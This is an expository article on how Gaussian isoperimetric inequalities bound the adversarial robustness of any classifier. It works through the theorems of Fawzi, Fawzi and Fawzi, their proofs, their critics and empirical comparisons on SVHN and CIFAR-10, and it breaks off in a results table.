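# Isoperimetric inequalities as limits on adversarial robustness: the argument of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi and its critics

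## What is an isoperimetric inequality, and how does it bear on adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. For example, a system may label a photograph of a cat "dog" after changes too small for a person to notice. Many researchers have tried to build systems without this weakness, and some have asked whether that is possible. One family of negative answers rests on isoperimetric inequalities, which are geometric theorems about how little boundary a region of a given size can have. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used one of these theorems to bound the robustness of every possible classifier, for data that a smooth generative model produces from Gaussian noise.

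The inputs that a system gets wrong form a region in space. If that region has a large boundary for its size, many correctly handled inputs lie just outside it, and a small change is enough to move them inside. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, under some common probability distributions, every region of non-negligible size has this property.

### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one of K labels. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to x that alters the classifier's answer or makes it wrong.

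Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the adversary may use. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10. This budget lets every colour value change by about 3% of its range.

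The choice of norm affects which perturbations are allowed. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 also allows an adversary to turn one pixel from black to white and change nothing else, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids. Neither norm captures what looks similar to a person. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the ball of allowed perturbations as a threat model, an explicit and reproducible statement of the adversary's power, rather than as a theory of perception.

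Most of the argument uses the ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, which consists of A and every point within distance ε of it. If A is a set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, A_ε is the set of inputs that an adversary can move into A by changing them by at most ε.

### From the sphere to the Gaussian

The oldest isoperimetric inequality is that, of all plane regions with a given area, the disc has the shortest perimeter. Ledoux (1994), in *Isoperimetry and Gaussian Analysis*, gives an equivalent form: of all sets with a given volume, the ball has the smallest ε-expansion. The two forms agree because expanding a region by a tiny ε on all sides adds an area of roughly ε times its perimeter. The expansion form makes sense in any space with a distance and a probability distribution, where an isoperimetric inequality is a lower bound on how much a set of given probability grows when expanded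 by ε.

On the surface of a sphere, the slowest-growing sets are caps, the pieces that a flat cut slices off. Ledoux credits this result to Paul Lévy and Erhard Schmidt, who found it independently. Expanding a hemisphere by a tenth of the radius increases its share of the surface from 50% to about 55% on an ordinary globe, but to more than 99.9% on a sphere in 1,000-dimensional space. Klartag (2026) explains in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions* that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies within a distance of order 1/√n of its equator, where n is the dimension, so adding a thin strip to a hemisphere is enough to cover almost the whole sphere. Since a hemisphere is the slowest case, any other set that fills half the sphere, however jagged or scattered, must also cover more than 99.9% after the same expansion.

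The Gaussian version is the one that Fawzi and his co-authors needed. A standard Gaussian vector in n dimensions has n independent coordinates, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Write Φ(t) for the probability that one such coordinate is at most t. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat hyperplane, for instance all points whose first coordinate is at most a, and this one has probability Φ(a). Sudakov and Tsirel'son (1974), in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures*, and Borell (1975), in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space*, independently proved the following, with distances in the ℓ2 norm:

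If a set A has Gaussian probability Φ(a), then A_ε has probability at least Φ(a + ε), for every ε ≥ 0.

Half-spaces attain equality. The dimension n appears nowhere in the statement.

Borell derives the Gaussian inequality from the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere. If a random point is drawn from a sphere of radius √N in a space of very many dimensions, the distribution of its first n coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian as N grows. Borell takes the set A and a half-space of slightly smaller probability and lifts both to the large sphere, where the half-space becomes a cap. By the spherical inequality, the lifted copy of A grows at least as fast as the cap. Letting N go to infinity gives the Gaussian statement.

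When a set expands very slightly, it gains the Gaussian probability lying along its boundary. The Gaussian density is highest at the origin and falls off in all directions, so a set that gains little should have a small boundary and keep it far from the origin. A half-space does this by putting all its probability on one side, which suggests why half-spaces grow slowest. Alt (2023) makes this intuition precise in *Gaussian noise stability and Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* by proving that, among all sets of a given probability, a half-space has its centre of mass furthest from the origin.

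A half-space with probability 1% begins 2.33 units from the origin and must expand by that distance to reach 50%. Two half-spaces on opposite sides of the origin, with 0.5% each, begin further out, at 2.58, but because both expand, together they reach 50% after only 1.90. In high dimension, a ball around the origin that holds 1% needs to expand even less, by about 1.65, because the length of a Gaussian vector varies very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An expanded half-space is still a half-space, so it remains the slowest-growing set of its size.

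### What the numbers look like

If a set has probability 1%, expanding it by 2.33 raises its probability to at least Φ(0), or 50%, because Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01. Expanding it by 4.65 raises its probability to at least 99%. This holds for sets of any shape in any number of dimensions. The table below gives the results for other starting probabilities. The distances are exact for half-spaces and upper limits for all other sets.

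| Probability of the set | Expansion needed for 50% | Expansion needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |

Whether 2.33 is a small distance depends on the dimension. Fawzi and colleagues compare such distances with the average length of a Gaussian vector, which lies between √(n−1) and √n. In 10,000 dimensions that is about 100, so expanding by 2.33 is a change of 2.3%. In one dimension a typical value is about 0.8, and 2.33 is almost three times as large. In absolute terms, sets grow at the same rate in every dimension, but in higher dimensions the points lie further from the origin and from each other. The table also shows that shrinking the set from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the halfway mark.

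Concentration of measure means that a small expansion of any set of non-negligible probability covers almost the whole space. The concentration function of a distribution, h(α, ε), is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have if the set itself has probability at least α. For the standard Gaussian and the ℓ2 norm, it equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), which restates the isoperimetric inequality. The inequality also limits how much functions vary. Alt derives from it that if a function's value changes by at most L per unit of distance, it exceeds its median by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2L²). In 10,000 dimensions, two random Gaussian vectors are about 141 apart, yet a function with L = 1 almost never differs from its median by more than 5.

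These results are for ℓ2 distances. Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to ℓ∞, and also to Gaussians that are stretched more in some directions than in others. For the standard Gaussian in ℓ∞, the formula stays the same, and the sets that expand most slowly are half-spaces that face along a single coordinate axis. But an ℓ∞ budget of 2.33 lets the adversary move every coordinate by 2.33, and about 98% of the coordinates of a Gaussian vector are smaller than that in absolute value, so the perturbation would be noticeable. The inequality therefore limits robustness strongly in ℓ2 but, for this distribution, only weakly in ℓ∞.

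### From sets to classifiers

Applying an isoperimetric inequality to a classifier requires choosing a set, which can be either the inputs in a class or the inputs the classifier gets wrong. The two choices lead to different theorems.

A classifier f divides the input space into K regions, one for each label. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and f gives half of them label A and half label B. The B region, expanded by 2, has probability at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, so at most 2.3% of all inputs carry label A and lie further than 2 from the B region. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so for at least 95% of inputs, some perturbation of length at most 2 changes the label. The argument depends on f only through the sizes of its two regions, so it applies equally to a neural network, a lookup table and a human judge.

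For the other choice, let c(x) be the true label of x. The error region is the set of inputs where f(x) ≠ c(x), and its probability α is the ordinary error rate. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input lies within ε of the error region. This is the probability of the region's ε-expansion, so it is at least h(α, ε). For example, if a classifier has 1% error on Gaussian inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within distance 2.33 of one it misclassifies.

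Prescott and colleagues use an exact form of this relation. They define intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness that any classifier with error at least α could have. This equals 1 − h(α, ε) because any set of inputs can be the error region of some classifier, including the set that grows slowest. That classifier may be very hard to find by training. Similarly, the inequality guarantees that a nearby mistake exists but gives the adversary no method for finding it.

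The two choices give different results for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Its error region is empty, and so is any expansion of that region, so the bound through errors no longer limits robustness, while the bound through classes is unchanged. Whether a perfect classifier can be vulnerable at 95% of inputs therefore depends on what counts as an adversarial example.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

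Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that the literature contained several definitions, often without saying so, and sorted them by what they compare with f(x′), the classifier's answer at the perturbed point x′:

- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The answer differs from the answer at the original point.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the perturbed point itself.
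- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original point.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi use the prediction-change definition. Prescott, Zhang and Evans use the error-region definition, as Diochnos and his co-authors recommend. Zhao uses the corrupted-instance definition, which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes as more practical in experiments because a test set usually has labels for the original images but not for the perturbed ones.

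The choice of definition often makes no difference. If the true label never changes within distance ε, then c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity. If the classifier was also right about the original input, the prediction-change definition coincides with both. These assumptions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph and a budget of 8/255, since a person sees the same object before and after the change.

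Without truth proximity, the definitions can disagree widely. Diochnos and his co-authors give an example with strings of random bits, where distance is the number of flipped bits and a rule answers "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks those 4 and another 96. The learned rule almost always answers "no", and it is wrong on about 6% of strings. An adversary must flip 50 bits on average to change its answer, so it looks very robust under prediction change. But the adversary never needs more than 5 flips to reach a string on which the learned rule is wrong, because setting the 4 shared bits to 1 makes the true answer "yes", while the learned rule almost always still answers "no".

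The perfect classifier (f = c) is the opposite case. Its adversarial risk is zero at every budget under the error-region definition, but may be close to 100% under the prediction-change definition. This is because a perturbation can move an input across a true boundary between classes, in which case the classifier rightly changes its answer.

The true labelling c also divides the space into pieces, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to it too. If the inputs are Gaussian and the two true classes are equally likely, at least 95% of inputs lie within distance 2 of an input with a different true label. Truth proximity therefore fails at exactly the perturbation budgets where the bound through classes is informative, and a change of prediction at those budgets need not be an error.

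## How does the argument of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi work?

Fawzi and colleagues assume that a smooth function turns Gaussian vectors into images. They need this assumption because photographs are not themselves Gaussian vectors. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and a random setting of the pixels almost never looks like anything. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the vectors, and its conclusion extends to the images because the function is smooth. If a short step from one vector leads to another class, the image also changes only a little. To derive their bound, they apply the inequality to the set of vectors in each class rather than to the set of misclassified vectors.

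### Earlier limits for simple classifiers

Two of the three authors had earlier proved narrower limits in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). These apply to linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, and to quadratic ones, which weigh squares and products of coordinates. Suppose that a linear classifier has threshold zero and error rate α, that the two classes are equally common, and that no input is longer than M. The average distance from an input to the decision boundary is then at most half the distance between the class means, plus 2Mα. If the means nearly coincide, every accurate linear classifier is fragile, however it was trained. The quadratic limit depends instead on the average squares and products of the coordinates, which can differ widely between classes with the same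 mean.

Their running example uses small images that contain one vertical or horizontal line, with the vertical images slightly brighter. A linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy by adding up the brightness, but a faint change in brightness then fools it. For images of four pixels and a brightness offset of 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line withstands perturbations of length up to about 0.71. In a test on handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled to length 1, perturbations with an average length of 0.08 fooled a linear classifier, while the most flexible classifier they tried required 0.32. They concluded that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are too inflexible for their tasks.

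They had also shown that linear classifiers withstand random noise far better than adversarial noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. All these results apply only to certain kinds of classifier. The 2018 theorem instead makes an assumption about the data, and under that assumption its limit on robustness applies to any classifier, however flexible.

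### The generator and its smoothness

A generator is a function g that turns a vector z from a latent space with d dimensions into an input x = g(z) with n dimensions. To produce a random image, one draws z from the standard Gaussian and applies g. Fawzi and colleagues had neural networks in mind, such as those in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Usually d is far smaller than n, and in their experiments it was 100.

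They express smoothness through a modulus of continuity, an increasing and invertible function ω such that, for all latent vectors z and z′,

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂).

Moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most ω(t). The distance between images can be in any norm, but the distance between latent vectors is always ℓ2. If ω(t) = Lt, the generator is Lipschitz with constant L. For example, the function g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz) wraps a line around a circle of radius 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 2π.

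Researchers often treat smoothness as a merit in a generator. They move along a straight line in latent space, check that the images change gradually, and take this as a sign that the generator has learned meaningful features. The smoothness assumption also allows some jumps, because ω(0) may be larger than zero. But if a generator has jumps of size J, ω⁻¹(ε) exists only for ε of at least J, so the theorem does not cover smaller perturbations. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi also give a version that allows the inequality to fail for a small fraction κ of latent vectors and subtracts κ from the final probability.

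Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi measure robustness in two ways. The in-distribution robustness of an image x, r_in(x), is the distance from x to the nearest output of the generator that the classifier labels differently. The unconstrained robustness, r_unc(x), is the distance to the nearest point of any kind that the classifier labels differently. Ordinary adversarial examples correspond to r_unc, since an adversary can alter pixels freely. The adversary may also use the generator's outputs, so r_unc(x) is never larger than r_in(x), and every upper limit on r_in is also an upper limit on r_unc.

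### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let f be any classifier with K labels, and let pᵢ be the probability that f assigns label i to a random image. Let t = ω⁻¹(ε), so that a latent step of length t changes the image by at most ε. The proof has five steps.

1. Pull the classes back to latent space. Let Bᵢ be the set of latent vectors z for which f(g(z)) = i. The sets B₁, …, B_K fill the latent space without overlapping, and Bᵢ has Gaussian probability pᵢ. They can have any shape, because f is arbitrary.
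2. Expand the union of the other classes. For a given label i, let Uᵢ be the union of all the sets except Bᵢ. Its probability is 1 − pᵢ, which equals Φ(aᵢ) if aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the t-expansion of Uᵢ has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t).
3. Remove Uᵢ from its expansion. What remains is a strip of Bᵢ, made up of the vectors with label i that lie within t of another class. The strip has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).
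4. Return to the images. For every z in the strip there is a vector z′ within distance t that has a different label. The images g(z) and g(z′) differ by at most ω(t) = ε, so r_in(g(z)) ≤ ε.
5. Sum over the classes. The strips do not overlap, because the sets Bᵢ do not, so their probabilities add up.

The result is Theorem 1:

P(r_in(x) ≤ ε) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(ε)) − Φ(aᵢ)].

The proof loses tightness only where it uses the Gaussian inequality and the smoothness assumption. It doesn't use the true labels or the input dimension n.

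A simpler formula holds if no class has a probability above 1/2. Every aᵢ is then at least zero, and a standard estimate of the Gaussian tail gives

Φ(a + t) ≥ 1 − (1 − Φ(a)) · √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2) · exp(−ta) for a ≥ 0.

The last factor is at most 1, so one can drop it. The strip then contains at least a fraction 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2) of its class. This fraction is the same for all classes, so it also holds for the data as a whole:

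P(r_in(x) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(ε)²/2).

For K equally likely classes, with K at least 5, keeping the last factor gives a stronger bound that depends on K:

P(r_in(x) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2) · exp(−t · √(log(K²/(4π log K)))), where t = ω⁻¹(ε).

The ε in the last exponent of the published formula is a misprint for t, since the lemma from which the formula follows gives t.

### Working the numbers

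Suppose that the generator is Lipschitz with constant L, that the classifier gives each of two labels to half the images, and that the budget is ε = 2L, so t = 2. By the simplified formula, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image with the other label. The exact formula raises this bound to 2Φ(2) − 1, or 95%. The simplified formula is much weaker for short steps. It gives a negative number below t = 0.67, while the exact formula already gives about 50% at t = 0.67.

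The table below shows the latent distances that the exact formula gives for equally likely classes. The last column is an upper limit on the average distance to another class, which Theorem 4 uses.

| Number of classes | A quarter of points lie within | Half lie within | 95% lie within | Average distance at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
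| 100 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

With ten classes, a quarter of points lie within 0.158 of another class in latent space. If that space has 100 dimensions, the typical vector has a length of just under 10, so 0.158 is about 1.6% of that. These latent distances hold for every generator, smooth or not, because smoothness is needed only to convert them into distances between images.

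The distances shrink as the number of classes grows. This agrees with experiments in which classifiers with more classes were easier to fool. In contrast, the earlier bounds of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard gave a guarantee that weakened as classes were added.

Whether a perturbation of 2L is small depends on the length of the image vectors. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about √d. If L is 1 after this rescaling, a perturbation of 2L is 20% of the length of a typical image for d = 100, and 2% for d = 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues therefore describe the vulnerability as severe when L is much smaller than √d. The latent dimension matters to the argument only through this comparison.

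The length of an image is a questionable standard for judging the size of a perturbation, though. Adding the same grey background to every image makes all the images longer, so the perturbation becomes relatively smaller even though the classification task is unchanged. The distance between two random images is a better standard because the background doesn't affect it. Two random latent vectors are about √(2d) apart, so their images are on average at most L√(2d) apart. A perturbation of 2L is therefore at least √(2/d) times the average distance between images, however smooth the generator is. This is 14% for d = 100 and 1.4% for d = 10,000. For a two-class problem with a 100-dimensional Lipschitz generator, the theorem cannot show that perturbations much smaller than 14% of the average distance between images would fool a classifier on 95% of them.

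### When the bound is exact

With two equally likely classes, some classifiers reach the limit exactly. This happens, for example, when the label depends only on the sign of the first latent coordinate and g stretches every distance as much as ω allows. The boundary between the classes is then a hyperplane through the origin of the latent space. The points within distance t of it have probability 2Φ(t) − 1, which is the value in Theorem 1.

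Fawzi and his co-authors infer that a robust classifier should have flat boundaries in latent space. The same boundaries may be strongly curved in the space of images, because the generator g is curved. This refines the earlier diagnosis that classifiers are too inflexible, since flexibility helps only if it follows the shape of the generator.

The bound is not exact for three or more classes, although they also state that it is exact for any number of classes with linear boundaries in latent space. Equality in the Gaussian inequality requires every class to be a half-space, and three half-spaces cannot fill a space without overlapping. Milman and Neeman, in *The Gaussian Double-Bubble and Multi-Bubble Conjectures* (2018), studied the partitions of Gaussian space with the least boundary. For K equal classes, with K at most d + 1, the best partition comes from K points at equal distances from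 one another, and each class consists of the vectors nearest to one of those points. Three classes form three sectors of 120 degrees.

For very small ε, even the best classifier with three equal classes has about 10% more points near a boundary than Theorem 1 guarantees. With ten classes, it has about 24% more. The theorem therefore somewhat overstates the robustness that a classifier could achieve on a ten-class problem.

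Trained generators can come close to this arrangement. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, trained a GAN with a three-dimensional latent space on three kinds of handwritten digit. The regions of latent space that produced the three digits nearly matched the three sectors.

Other classifiers can be far less robust than the limit. Suppose a classifier divides the latent space into cubes of side 1 that alternate between two labels, like a checkerboard. A point keeps its label under all steps of length t only if every one of its d coordinates is at least t away from the nearest cube wall. Each coordinate satisfies this with probability at most 1 − t when t is at most 1/2, so at least 1 − (1 − t)^d of all points lie within t of the other label. For d = 100 and t = 0.05, this is more than 99%. With a flat boundary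 that also gives half the points each label, only 4% of points would be that close. An accuracy score alone might not distinguish the two classifiers.

### Theorem 2: perturbations outside the data

Theorem 1 limits in-distribution robustness, but real adversaries may use inputs outside the generator's range. Theorem 2 shows that a limit on unconstrained robustness that applies to all classifiers can be at most twice as strong as the best such limit on in-distribution robustness.

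The proof modifies a given classifier f. The new classifier f̃ gives each point x′ the label that f gives to the generator output nearest to x′. The two classifiers agree on the generator's outputs, so they have the same accuracy and in-distribution robustness.

Now let x be an output of the generator and let x′ be any point to which f̃ gives a different label. Let y be the output nearest to x′. Since x is also an output, y is at least as close to x′ as x is. By the triangle inequality,

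‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − y‖ ≤ 2‖x − x′‖.

Since y is an output with a different label from x, ‖x − y‖ is at least r_in(x). Every x′ that changes the label f̃ assigns is therefore at least r_in(x)/2 away from x, so r_unc(x) ≥ r_in(x)/2.

The factor of two can matter for the generator that wraps a line around a circle. Suppose f gives one label to almost the whole circle and another to a tiny arc opposite x. The nearest output with the other label is then almost a full diameter from x. The new classifier extends the tiny arc into a thin wedge that reaches the centre of the circle, so an adversary who may leave the circle needs to travel only a radius. If the outputs filled a flat region and distances were in the ℓ2 norm, projecting onto the region would never increase a distance, and the factor of two would disappear.

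Theorem 2 also describes a defence, which is to replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues point out that Defense-GAN, published shortly before, worked this way. The defence requires an accurate generator and a reliable search for the nearest image. It can remove the weaknesses that lie outside the data, but the limit in Theorem 1 still applies.

### Theorem 3: perturbations that fool two classifiers

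Adversarial perturbations often transfer, meaning that a perturbation made to fool one classifier also fools another. Theorem 3 concerns two classifiers f and h that disagree on a fraction of at most δ of the generated images. If no class of f has a probability above 1/2 − δ, then with probability at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(ε)²/2) − 2δ

a random image has a single perturbation of size at most ε that changes the answers of both classifiers.

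The proof repeats that of Theorem 1 with a different set. For each label i, it expands the set of latent vectors that neither classifier labels i, which has probability at least 1/2. If both classifiers label a vector i and it lies within t of this set, then moving it by at most t can change both labels. Subtracting the vectors on which the classifiers disagree lowers the total probability by at most 2δ, since each such vector counts once under the label from f and once under the label from h.

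Two classifiers that each have 1% error disagree on at most 2% of images. For a ten-class problem and ω⁻¹(ε) = 2, at least 79% of images therefore have a shared perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues offer this as an explanation of transfer, but it is only a partial one. The theorem does not guarantee that a perturbation found by an adversary who can query only f will be a shared one. The two classifiers may also change to different wrong answers.

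### Theorem 4: generators that are only approximately right

No generator reproduces a real dataset exactly. Theorem 4 assumes instead that the generated distribution is within a 1-Wasserstein distance δ of the real one. This means that one can pair random real images with random generated ones so that the two images in a pair are δ apart on average. The theorem also requires ω to be concave, so that its slope never increases. It then limits the average perturbation needed for real images:

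average of r_unc(x) ≤ ω(Σᵢ [φ(aᵢ) − aᵢΦ(−aᵢ)]) + δ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

The sum inside ω is an upper bound on the average latent distance to another class. It comes from integrating, over all t, the largest share of points that can lie further than t from another class under Theorem 1. Because ω is concave, the average image distance is at most ω of the average latent distance.

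The term δ comes from pairing each real image X with a generated image X′. If f gives them different labels, X′ is an adversarial example for X, at distance ‖X − X′‖. If f gives them the same label, the generated image nearest to X′ with another label is an adversarial example for X. The average distance from X to these adversarial examples is at most δ plus the average in-distribution robustness of the generated images.

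As the number K of equal classes grows, the upper bound on the average latent distance tends to zero very slowly. It falls from about 0.47 for ten classes to 0.28 for a thousand, and is still about 0.20 for a million. The closed formula that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi give, log(4π log K)/√(2 log K), is much looser, at 1.57 for ten classes and 1.20 for a thousand.

Theorem 4 is weaker than Theorem 1 because it bounds only an average. It is also of little use unless δ is small. If generated images typically lie further from real ones than the perturbations in question, δ dominates the bound. A generator may have a large δ even if its images look good.

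### What if people are robust?

Theorem 1 also applies to the true labelling and to a person's judgements. So if natural images came from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space, small perturbations would change what people see in most images.

Fawzi and colleagues also argue in reverse that if people are robust to all small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. They see no contradiction at d = 100, where the bound still permits fairly large perturbations, but warn that one could arise as researchers build generators with more latent dimensions. They recommend generators with few dimensions or with jumps between classes, such as a conditional generator, which uses a different function for each class.

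The premise that people are robust has weakened since 2018. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected the answers, and people also withstand random noise of the same size. But perturbations designed using a network trained to resist adversarial examples changed about 90% of answers at an ℓ2 budget of 30. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, that budget changes each value by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a perturbation was designed to steer people towards a particular category, participants chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

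Smaller perturbations have weaker effects. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, changed each colour value by at most 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices matched the networks' outputs only a few percentage points more often than chance. People therefore pick up some of the signal, but they can still clearly see the original object.

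There are exceptions even at the usual budgets. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that made most observers see a road where the original picture showed a house. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives the example of faint line drawings laid over photographs. The drawings are small in norm but carry meaning for a viewer.

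So people are much more robust than ordinary networks, but not robust enough for the reverse argument to rule out smooth generators. If nearly everyone sees a road in the altered picture, one could also say that its true label has changed.

### How smooth can an image generator be?

A more direct test of the assumption is whether a smooth function can produce the data at all. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) uses the same Gaussian inequality to show that data in well-separated clusters require a steep generator. For two equally likely, round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, the generator's Lipschitz constant L is at least σ · exp(D²/8σ²). If the clusters are 6σ apart, L is at least 90σ. A perturbation of 2L is then at least 180σ, or 30 times the distance between the clusters,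 so the Lipschitz version of Theorem 1 gives no useful bound. If the data lie on entirely disconnected regions, no Lipschitz generator exists.

The general version of the theorem gives a more informative bound in this example, because ω need not be a straight line. In one dimension, the increasing function that turns a Gaussian into these two clusters is very steep in the middle and gentle elsewhere. A latent step of 2 moves a point by at most about 7σ, so by Theorem 1 at least 95% of points lie within that distance of the other class. If the classifier's boundary is midway between the clusters, 95% of points actually lie within about 4.6σ of it. The bound is therefore informative, but it is about as large as the gap between the clusters, so it does not rule out a robust classifier when the classes are far apart.

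Salmona and colleagues also trained generators on two such clusters. A GAN and a variational autoencoder, which both turn Gaussian vectors into data in one pass, put unwanted points between the clusters. The share of such points was about the minimum that the inequality allows for each network's Lipschitz constant. A diffusion model, which turns noise into data through many small steps, separated the clusters well. No single step was steep, but the function formed by all the steps was probably much steeper. The same limit therefore creates a trade-off between smoothness and quality in generators. It also means that an "in-distribution" adversarial example may be an in-between image that the generator can produce but that resembles no real photograph.

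Salmona and colleagues considered it an open question whether natural images form well-separated clusters. They suggested that the success of GANs on photographs of faces was evidence against strong separation, at least for images of faces.

Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, gives conditions under which the smoothness assumption holds for flow matching, a modern type of generator. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity at every point and time, and the generator moves Gaussian points along these velocities until they become data. Stéphanovitch proves that the ideal flow is a Lipschitz function whose constant does not grow with the dimension if the data occupy a convex region and have a weakly log-concave density. Such a density is the product of a single-peaked factor, with tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's, and a factor whose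 logarithm varies at a limited rate.

For data of this kind, the latent space has as many dimensions as the data, and Theorem 1 applies with a constant L that does not depend on the number of dimensions. But separated regions do not form a convex set, and images confined to a low-dimensional surface have no density in pixel space, so the result may well not cover photographs.

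## What does their bound predict for real image datasets?

Fawzi and colleagues tested their theorem on two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN contains pictures of house numbers, and the task is to name the digit in the middle. Nobody knows the process that generates such photographs, so they trained a generator on each collection and treated it as the source of the data. Both generators were DCGANs, an early type of GAN built from convolutional layers, with d = 100 latent dimensions. To apply the theorem, they had to estimate how smooth each generator was.

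### Estimating the smoothness

A single very steep spot in latent space would spoil a bound that has to hold everywhere. They therefore used the version of the theorem that ignores a fraction κ of latent vectors. For a latent step t, let ω_κ(t) be the smallest distance such that, for all but a fraction κ of latent vectors, no step of length t or less changes the image by more than that distance. If p(t) is the share of latent vectors that Theorem 1 places within t of another class, then

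P(r_in(x) ≤ ω_κ(t)) ≥ p(t) − κ.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi aimed for 25% on the right-hand side, p(t) − κ. With ten equally likely classes, p(t) reaches 25% at t = 0.158, but κ must then be zero, so the bound has to include even the latent vectors where the generator is steepest. At t = 0.36, p(t) is 50%, so κ can be 25% and the bound can ignore the steepest quarter of latent vectors. Every choice of t gives a valid bound, so one can try several and keep the lowest.

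They estimated ω_κ(t) from 100 random latent vectors. For each one, they used up to 1,000 steps of gradient ascent to look within distance t for the vector whose image differed most from the original vector's image. Their estimate was the image distance that a fraction 1 − κ of the 100 results stayed below.

They report the 25th percentile of the normalised robustness, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point with a different label, divided by the average length of an image. A value of 0.10 means that, for a quarter of images, a perturbation at most a tenth as long as the average image can change the label. For the trained networks, they searched for perturbations with DeepFool, an algorithm that repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards the nearest boundary of that approximation.

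### The limits and the trained networks

On SVHN, they compared the limit with a small two-layer network (LeNet) and two deeper ones:

| SVHN | Limit | LeNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | – | 11% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Robustness in latent space | 0.016 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | 0.0066 |
| In-distribution robustness | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Unconstrained robustness | 0.36 | 0.0039 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

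On CIFAR-10, one of the three networks had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial examples generated during training:

| CIFAR-10 | Limit | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | – | 5.5% | 3.9% | 16.0% |
| Robustness in latent space | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
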